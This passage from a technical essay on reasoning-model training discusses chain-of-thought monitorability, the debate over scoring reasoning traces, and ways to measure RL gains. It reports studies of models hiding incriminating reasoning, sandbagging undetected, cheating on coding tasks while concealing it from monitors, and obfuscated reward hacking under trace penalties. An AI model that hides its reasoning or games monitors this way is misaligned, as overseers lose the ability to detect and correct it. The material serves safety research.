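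These experiments used short puzzles and models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, so the rate of 19 in 40 doesn't apply to a large model that spends hours on a software project. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes its next token, so on a long task it has to store intermediate results, often in the trace.

*Where does hint following and concealment arise* reports that eleven models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones, but wrote out the computation when using a hint required real computation. This fits Yu and colleagues' results, in which reasoning improved accuracy mainly on tasks where CIR or SR was high.

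Studies of larger models usually measure *monitorability*, which is how well a monitor, often another model that reads the trace, can predict something about a model's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, from December 2025, found that models which reason for longer tend to be easier to monitor. A small model reasoning at length could match a larger one reasoning briefly and was easier to monitor, but it used more computation. The paper also found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to degrade monitorability much on average. However, on tasks where the models could manage with less reasoning, their traces got shorter during training and monitorability fell.

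OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published nine months later with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its traces and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the company's more detailed system card calls the decrease "substantial" and finds it across most output lengths, so shorter outputs are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

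OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitors. It found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text, which suggests that the risk is mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra also broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour across more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Those results are reassuring if the flags depend on the model's actions, but a monitor that relied on traces would also raise fewer flags if the traces revealed less.

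In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, and colleagues examined why monitorability might fall. They studied two indirect signs: how well a model can reason without writing anything, and how well it can control its trace. Base models that predict text better could do more without a trace, as could models with certain changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by models could increase control over the trace. The researchers call the two signs imperfect, but expect traces to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable.

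The finding about control contrasts with an earlier study in which RLVR greatly reduced models' control over their traces (The Decoder, *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, March 2026). Both results can be correct if the effect depends on the model and the training data, so developers should measure it in each training run instead of assuming its direction.

A long task therefore only partly ensures that the trace shows what produced the result. It forces a model to write down only the steps it can't do without writing, and better models have fewer such steps. The decision that matters most may also need little reasoning. An agent may need hundreds of lines of reasoning to repair a program but hardly any to open a colleague's private file while doing so. The trace can be an accurate record of the reasoning behind the repair and still omit the reason for opening the file.

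### The dispute over scoring the trace

A developer who finds that traces are vague or misleading will want to reward better ones, and such rewards can change the text. DeepSeek's reward for using one language made R1's traces easier to read, and Yu and colleagues' bonuses made small models' reasoning easier to follow.

A model may learn to write whatever the grader rewards. Suppose a coding agent gets a reward of 1 for passing, and passes 90% of the time if it cheats and 40% if it works honestly. A grader subtracts 1 whenever the trace mentions cheating. On average, honest work earns 0.4, cheating that the trace mentions earns 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and cheating that it doesn't mention earns 0.9. The penalty discourages the open cheating that a reader could have caught and leaves hidden cheating with the highest reward.

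Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found that rewarding a model for satisfying a monitor that reads its trace can help at first, but that training too hard on this reward teaches the model to hide its intentions and keep cheating (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, 2025).

Researchers from several companies and institutes took up the same concern in a July 2025 position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). It argues that monitoring traces is useful but imperfect and possibly fragile, and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Some of the people who had agreed on this came into dispute after Astra's release. TNW (2026) describes reports, which OpenAI had not confirmed, that the company may have deliberately limited the visibility of the model's reasoning to improve its capabilities.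 Pachocki replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting".

### The case for scoring only results

If graders never see the trace, training doesn't directly reward a model for making the trace look good. The reward is also no lower when the trace admits cheating, so readers may still find such admissions. This is the main argument for scoring only results, and it is a strong one for anyone who relies on traces to catch misbehaviour.

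In late September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines for reinforcement learning. The guidelines recommend that automated graders not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring, according to the Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

The best evidence for the position is OpenAI's December 2025 finding that large-scale reinforcement learning had left monitorability mostly intact, and the hidden cheating that appeared when Baker and colleagues rewarded the trace. The evidence against it is that traces can deteriorate even when nobody scores them. Yu and colleagues rewarded only the answers, yet their small models' traces became empty as the models learned some tasks. Pachocki and his colleagues attribute part of the expected decline to pretraining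 and architecture, which a rule about graders doesn't affect.

Hiding the trace from graders is therefore a good precaution, but it can't make a model write down reasoning it doesn't need to write. OpenAI seems to accept this, since it concluded from the Astra results that developers need ways of checking a model other than reading its reasoning. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from 1 December, also reports that the company wants the requirements for crossing the first shared capability threshold to focus on monitorability.

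### The case for scoring traces with safeguards

Advocates of scoring traces with safeguards argue that if monitorability can deteriorate by accident, developers should train for it deliberately. The difficulty is finding a reward that doesn't teach the model to please a particular reader.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a trace for how much it reveals about the model's own output, whether or not the output is good. They sample n attempts at one prompt x, each with a trace z and an output o. The reward for attempt i is

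rᵢ = (1/length of oᵢ) × [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log(average of π(oᵢ | x, zₖ) over all n traces)]

where π(o | x, z) is the probability that the model gives to output o after prompt x and trace z. Suppose there are four attempts, and a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of the other three. The average is 0.35, and the reward is log(0.8/0.35) = 0.83. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after every trace, its own trace reveals nothing special about it and the reward is 0.

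The method has several safeguards. It uses no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to fool. It concentrates on the least informative traces, so the model can't raise its score just by improving traces that are already clear. It also penalises the model if the outputs that follow a given trace drift from those of the original model, which discourages it from turning ordinary words into a private code.

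In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had trained to cheat on short programming problems and to hide this from a monitor. They then applied their reward with and without the penalty for drift:

| Model | Attempts that cheat | Real solutions | Cheating that the monitor catches | Honest work wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
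| Reward without the penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward with the penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the full method, undetected cheating fell from about 85% of attempts to about 17%, mostly because the model cheated less. The monitor still missed 63% of the remaining cheating. Anwar and colleagues distinguish between *revelation*, in which a model does the same thing but describes it more openly, and *replacement*, in which it starts to do something else. Their reward is not designed to favour either. It was fortunate that replacement occurred here, but a reward that changes behaviour in ways nobody chose needs careful testing.

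They also trained a 120-billion-parameter model to write shorter traces. This lowered its monitorability on science questions, as rated by a judging model, from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Their method recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On AIME it recovered only 24%. The original loss was small, so this experiment gives less reason for confidence than the one on cheating.

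The reward also doesn't always reflect faithfulness. If every attempt at a question reaches the same short answer, each trace predicts that answer about equally well and gets almost no reward, even if the trace is faithful. A false explanation that reliably accompanies one answer would score well. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't get better at manipulating its traces.

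Other methods do use monitors. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tested three ways of training models on specific interventions, including reinforcement learning with rewards from a monitor. Monitorability generally improved on both of the paper's scores, although they sometimes led to different conclusions about the same task. Anwar and colleagues cite earlier work in which rewarding a monitor's accuracy brought only limited and inconsistent gains. These results don't show that the approach would stay safe under the much longer training that the largest models undergo, where Baker and colleagues' result is most worrying.

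### The case for supervising process throughout

An outcome label influences a trace only to the extent that the trace affects the result. When the model can do a task without reasoning, the label has almost no influence on the trace, which may turn into filler. Someone who needs sound work that others can check, as in medicine or accounting, has good reason to reward those qualities throughout training.

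The closest evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on explanations. Its answers became more accurate and relied more on its reasoning, which also became easier to check. But they supervised the reasoning only at the start of training and then used outcome rewards. Step-level credit and rubric rewards for sound reasoning give more continuous feedback, and both have improved answers in mathematics. No one has yet tested on long agent tasks whether constant supervision would make a model reason better or just write more acceptable text.

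Separating an agent's actions from its reasoning resolves part of this disagreement. A grader can tell without reading the reasoning that an agent opened a private file, deleted a backup or edited a test. Penalising such actions puts no direct pressure on the trace. OpenAI's guidelines fit this approach, because they recommend that developers keep the reasoning hidden from graders and penalise models that try to exploit their training environment.

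Most developers of agents should probably follow that combination, scoring results and actions, leaving the reasoning unscored, and using a small set of clear explanations before reinforcement learning to teach the model to write well. If users need an explanation, the developer can ask for one in the final answer and score that, while keeping the trace for monitoring. The reward from Anwar and colleagues is promising enough to try as a separate stage afterwards, as long as the team compares the model before and after with monitors not used in training. A team with a maths model whose traces nobody uses for oversight risks less and can score the reasoning more freely.

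Whichever policy a team chooses, it can test how much its own model relies on the trace. With ten cuts in each of 200 traces, CIR requires 2,000 forced answers, each only a few tokens long. For an agent, the team can measure the next action instead of the final answer. In the moto attempt, the team would delete the thought about the neighbouring function, rerun the step several times, and count how often the agent still searches for that function. If it nearly always does, the thought wasn't needed for the search. If the searches mostly stop, the trace influenced the agent at that step, although something the trace leaves out may have influenced it too.

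## Measuring what the training gained

A model's pass@1, the usual measure, can rise after training because the model reasons better. It can also rise because the model has learned to finish its answers within the length limit, to reliably solve problems it used to solve only occasionally, or to solve problems it previously couldn't.

The difference affects what a team should do next. If an agent already solves a task one time in five, training that makes it succeed every time is very valuable, even if the agent learns nothing new. A team whose agent has never managed the task may need a better starting model instead.

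### Why the base model overtakes

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with the same models after RLVR on maths, programming and questions about images. They tried to separate reliability from new ability by giving the models up to hundreds of attempts at each problem. Pass@k mainly reflects how reliably a model succeeds when k, the number of attempts, is small, and shows whether the model can solve the problem at all when k is large.

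The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

Two invented problems show how this can happen. Before training, a model solves the first in 10% of its attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 60% and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 6% to 30%, but its average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%, because even a 2% success rate almost always gives at least one success in 256 attempts.

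With so many attempts, a base model could reach some answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the traces for the hardest grade-school problems each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound trace for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. The pattern was the same in programming, where passing every test by guessing is very hard.

"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concludes that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and doesn't teach it new kinds of reasoning. The base model could also solve nearly all the AIME 2024 problems that the trained model solved. It also gave high probabilities to the trained model's traces, although the paper checked this on only two problems. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more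 problems than its base model however many attempts each was allowed, so a teacher's traces can apparently add something that RLVR did not.

This is strong evidence about the models they tested, but a falling pass@256 shows only that a model lost more problems than it gained. Yue and colleagues also left open whether longer training, or training agents over many turns, would change the result.

### Evidence from longer training

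In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that the losses can hide real gains. They trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model for 20 epochs, or passes through the training problems, with eight attempts at each problem. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the estimated success rate on that problem is 12.5%, and its pass@256 is already almost 100%. Further training on the problem can't raise its pass@256, but still concentrates the model on fewer kinds of solution. Between epochs 5 and 20, the model's pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

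Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of failures, but a method that scores each wrong answer −1 and doesn't subtract the group's average can still make those answers less likely. Even during ordinary training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times. Some of these gains are probably chance, because a base model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing it 256 times in a row.

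Tasks that a base model almost certainly can't do give clearer evidence. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model failed every problem in an artificial family of tasks, even with 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved the whole family. This disproves the claim that RLVR can never add an ability, although one narrow family of tasks doesn't show how often RLVR adds one.

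*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers an explanation for the conflicting results. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 above the base model's only when pretraining had not covered the task heavily and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Pretraining heavily covers the tasks in standard maths and programming benchmarks, which may be why Yue and colleagues saw no expansion there.

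The effect of longer training is less clear. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes an early stage in which the model exploits solutions it already favours and may lose others, and a later stage in which it explores and can gain new ones. Liu and colleagues trained models for an unusually long time in their ProRL project and reported such gains on puzzles where the base model did poorly. But in Chen and colleagues' experiment, 15 more epochs on the same problems lowered pass@256. More training probably helps only while it includes problems that the model is just beginning to solve.

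On ordinary benchmarks, most gains still seem to come from abilities the base model already had. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school maths problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The paper attributes most of the effect of short training to better formatting and finds a modest gain in reasoning after longer training.

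*MATH-Beyond* (2025) is a more direct test for new abilities. It uses problems that base models fail in 1,024 attempts and measures the share that a trained model can solve, so losses on other problems can't cancel out the gains. Such a test should also include a fresh set of attempts by the base model, because a problem it solves once in a thousand attempts on average has a 36% chance of going unsolved in the first 1,024.

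### Splitting a gain into its parts

Pass@k leaves out another possible cause of a higher score. Every model has a limit on how much it can write, and an answer that it doesn't finish scores zero. The score is therefore

score = share of answers finished × accuracy of finished answers

Suppose training raises the share of finished answers from 60% to 80% and their accuracy from 70% to 75%. The score rises from 0.60 × 0.70 = 42% to 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%. The gain of 18 points splits into

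finishing: (0.80 − 0.60) × 0.75 = 15 points

reliability: 0.60 × (0.75 − 0.70) = 3 points

Most of this gain comes from answering within the limit, and a larger one might have given the untrained model much of the same gain. One of the 15 points comes from the two improvements acting together (0.20 × 0.05), so counting it toward the other improvement would give 14 and 4.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), an October preprint, applies this split to 20 released models trained with outcome rewards. The models have 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and all started from models that already wrote long reasoning. Each trained model and its base model attempted every problem in sets of physics and maths questions eight times, with several limits on length.

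Yang separates a third part, *reach*, meaning success on problems that the base model can't solve. A problem counts as unsolved if a model finishes all eight attempts and gets every one wrong. Eight attempts can easily miss an ability, so Yang subtracts the base model's success on problems that the trained model can't solve.

Suppose the base model leaves 10 problems unsolved in a set of 100, and the trained model averages 20% on those 10. They add 2 points to the trained model's score. If the trained model leaves 8 unsolved and the base model averages 15% on those, they add 1.2 points to the base model's score. Reach is the difference, 0.8 points. The finishing and reliability parts are then calculated so that all three parts add up to the total change.

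### What 20 released models gained

With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in scores came from whether models finished their answers. This figure includes losses as well as gains, because models trained to write at length finished less often under a tight limit. Models mostly left answers unfinished because they lacked space, not knowledge. On problems where training had helped models finish within 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the base models 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the base models scored 80% on the same problems. On problems chosen the same way at 8,000 tokens, the extra space closed most but not all of the gap.

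The results were different at the limit used in each model's training. For 16 of the 20 models, the base model already finished at least 93% of its physics answers at that limit. These 16 models gained an average of 3.2 points from reliability and 0.2 from finishing. The other four gained an average of 7.8 points from finishing and 0.2 from reliability.

The simple split can understate reliability. A model that starts finishing harder problems will get more of them wrong, which lowers its average accuracy even if it has improved on every problem. Yang corrects for this by measuring accuracy on problems both models finish. On this measure, ProRL v2, the successor to the long-trained model, gains 2.3 points in reliability instead of losing 2.6.

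Reach was at most 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. In most cases the base model solved the problem when given more attempts, the result disappeared when the models tried again, or the answers differed only in form. Five cases (3.5%) held up as real differences in physics.

A gain in reliability may reflect better reasoning. To test this, Yang compared traces from a sample of 40 problems that the base model sometimes solved and the trained model solved more often. On 12, the compared answers differed only in form or grading. On 26 of the other 28, a model reading the traces found a step that decided the result, and that step always appeared in the base model's attempts. On 17 of those 26, the base model's wrong attempts mentioned the step but didn't carry it through. Training seems to have made these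 models better at following through on ideas they already had, which improves their reasoning without adding a new method.

The finding about reach has several limits. It comes from a preprint by a single researcher. Language models read most of the traces, and one person checked a sample. The base models had already learned from long reasoning traces, which probably left less for reinforcement learning to add. Because reach subtracts losses, a model that gained five problems and lost five others would have a reach of zero.

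The definition of "unsolved" matters most. If the base model never gets a problem right but leaves at least one of its eight attempts unfinished, the problem doesn't count towards reach. At the training limits, such problems accounted for between a tenth and a third of the gain. Counting them as unsolved would raise ProRL v2's reach from zero to 6.7 points. The study is therefore good evidence that most gains come from finishing and reliability, but it can't show whether prolonged training adds new abilities.

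### Agents that can look things up

A maths model has only the problem and what it learned in training, while an agent can obtain new information as it works. For example, if the task is to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent allowed one search per attempt can find the director's name but can't then look up the person, however many attempts it makes. With two searches, it can use the name from the first result in the second query. If training teaches an agent to chain searches this way, it could solve problems that the base model never solves.

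Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 questions of this two-step kind. They varied the number of attempts and the limit on searches per attempt. With 64 attempts and up to five searches in each, the base model solved 77 questions and a version trained with GRPO solved 81. A third version, fine-tuned on expert examples for the same training questions, solved 73.

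With a single attempt, the base model did slightly better than the GRPO version, at 36.3% against 33.5%, but the GRPO version pulled ahead as the number of attempts grew. This is the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found. However, the GRPO version's lead was only four questions. It solved five that the base model missed and missed one that the base model solved, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. The evidence that GRPO did better than fine-tuning is stronger, because the GRPO version solved nine questions that the fine-tuned version missed and missed only one that the fine-tuned version solved. Fine-tuning also cut the average number of different search sequences per question from 40 to 15, while GRPO raised it slightly.

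Zhai and colleagues say that GRPO expanded what the agent could do, but they also find that it mostly shifted the agent towards strategies the base model already had. Neither the base model nor the GRPO version benefited from searches after the second. The gain seems to come from making better use of the search results.

A larger gain comes from AppWorld, the simulated world of apps and people described earlier. Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on only 24 scenarios, with three tasks in each. The reward was the share of a task's tests that passed. The trained agent then attempted new tasks, including a harder set that involved apps it hadn't seen in training:

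| Model | Ordinary test tasks | Harder tasks with new apps |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.2% | 21.0% |
| Fine-tuned once on its own successes | 47.9% | 26.4% |
| Repeated rounds of such fine-tuning | 58.3% | 32.8% |
| GRPO | 58.0% | 39.5% |
| The study's own method | 71.3% | 45.7% |

The study's method resembles GRPO but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and it makes several updates from each batch of attempts. The gain on unseen apps shows that the agent learned more than the solutions to 24 scenarios. The agent also became more consistent, completing all three tasks in 53.6% of ordinary scenarios, up from 18.6%.

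Some of the learned habits would help with almost any app. After training, the agent looked up documentation about 1.6 times as often and gave up after a failed call a third as often. Words such as "assuming" became about 30 times rarer in its reasoning. In one task, the agent had to remind the user's roommates about unpaid requests. The untrained model assumed who the roommates were and sent reminders to the wrong people, while the trained one looked them up in the phone's contacts.

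These scores are averages over single attempts, so they don't show whether the untrained agent would have solved the same tasks with more attempts. ThinkingBox's rise from 38 to 107 tasks passed on all 20 attempts is clearer evidence that training made the agent more reliable, but it doesn't show whether the agent can now solve tasks it couldn't solve before. *KARL* (2026), a project on search agents, compares tasks by how often the base model solved them in 16 attempts. Its trained agent solved some tasks that the base model had failed every time, but 16 attempts are too few to establish that the base model couldn't solve them.

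Newer results suggest that useful habits carry over to other tools. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), training on about 2,000 general agent tasks raised pass@1 by 7.8 points on MCP Atlas and by 9.8 points on a test of retail customer service. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) compared 100 trajectories from before and after reinforcement learning. The trained agent relied less on general shell commands and more on tools made for the task. It was also better at checking its own changes and recovering from errors, though recovery was still its weakest skill.

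A score can also rise while an agent loses a skill. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose training accuracy improved while it answered without its tools more and more often. This might be harmless for sums the model can do without tools, but it would be serious in an agent that needs current information. Teams should count how often an agent calls tools, checks its work and recovers from errors, as well as how often it succeeds.

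### A test protocol

A fair test needs a different checker from the one that supplied the training labels, because the model may have learned to exploit the original. For code, the second checker could be a new set of tests written by different people. For other tasks, people could blindly review a random sample of the model's outputs.

The test tasks should differ from the training tasks in more than wording. Tasks from the same software project or scenario often share a solution, so they should all go in either the training set or the test set. Including some test tasks with unfamiliar tools, as AppWorld does, shows whether the learning transfers. The team should use a separate set of tasks to choose the training settings and the final version of the model, because picking the best of ten versions by their test scores would inflate the result.

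Both models need the same limits on tokens, tool calls and time, and the team should report how often each finishes. For an agent, finishing means submitting its work before it runs out of tokens or turns. The team should test at more than one limit, because the result can depend on it. In Yang's study, three models scored below their base models on physics at 16,000 tokens but not at the longer limits used in their training. Good choices are the limit the agent will have in use, its training limit, and a larger one.

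Repeated attempts separate reliability (how often a model solves a task) from reach (whether it can solve the task at all), but measuring reach takes more attempts. Eight to 20 attempts per task give a reasonable picture of reliability. If a model solves a task 5% of the time, it needs 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success, and if it solves the task 1% of the time, it needs 299. The team can save money by running the extra attempts only on tasks that one model solved and the other never did, whichever model solved them.

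The number of test tasks also matters. If the change in success rate varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, a test of 300 tasks measures the average change to within about 3.4 points either way. That is precise enough to detect AppWorld's gain, but not a reach of 2 points.

Finally, the team should train two control models. The first learns from unfiltered traces, chosen at random whether they passed or failed. The second learns from traces selected by shuffled labels. For each task, the team shuffles the passes and fails among the attempts, then keeps those that now have a pass. This preserves the number of traces per task but removes any connection between the label and the attempt. All three trained models should get the same number of traces and training steps. With invented scores, the comparison might look like this:

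| Model | Score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40% | |
| Trained on unfiltered traces | 45% | 5 points from practice on such traces |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 46% | 1 point from a different mix of tasks |
| Trained with real labels | 52% | 6 points from choosing better attempts |

Without the controls, the team would credit the labels with all 12 points. For GRPO, the team can shuffle the rewards within each group of attempts, which serves the same purpose as the second control. This is necessary because Qwen models have improved when trained on random rewards. The team should train each version at least three times with different random seeds, since a gap of a few points between single runs may be chance.

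The same attempts can also show whether reasoning improved, if reviewers check a sample of traces for soundness and the team reports a measure such as CoT-Pass@K alongside the ordinary one. The extra attempts needn't be expensive. Li and colleagues' estimate for Claude Opus 5 implies a cost of about 32 cents per attempt, so 300 more attempts at each of 20 disputed tasks would cost about $1,900.
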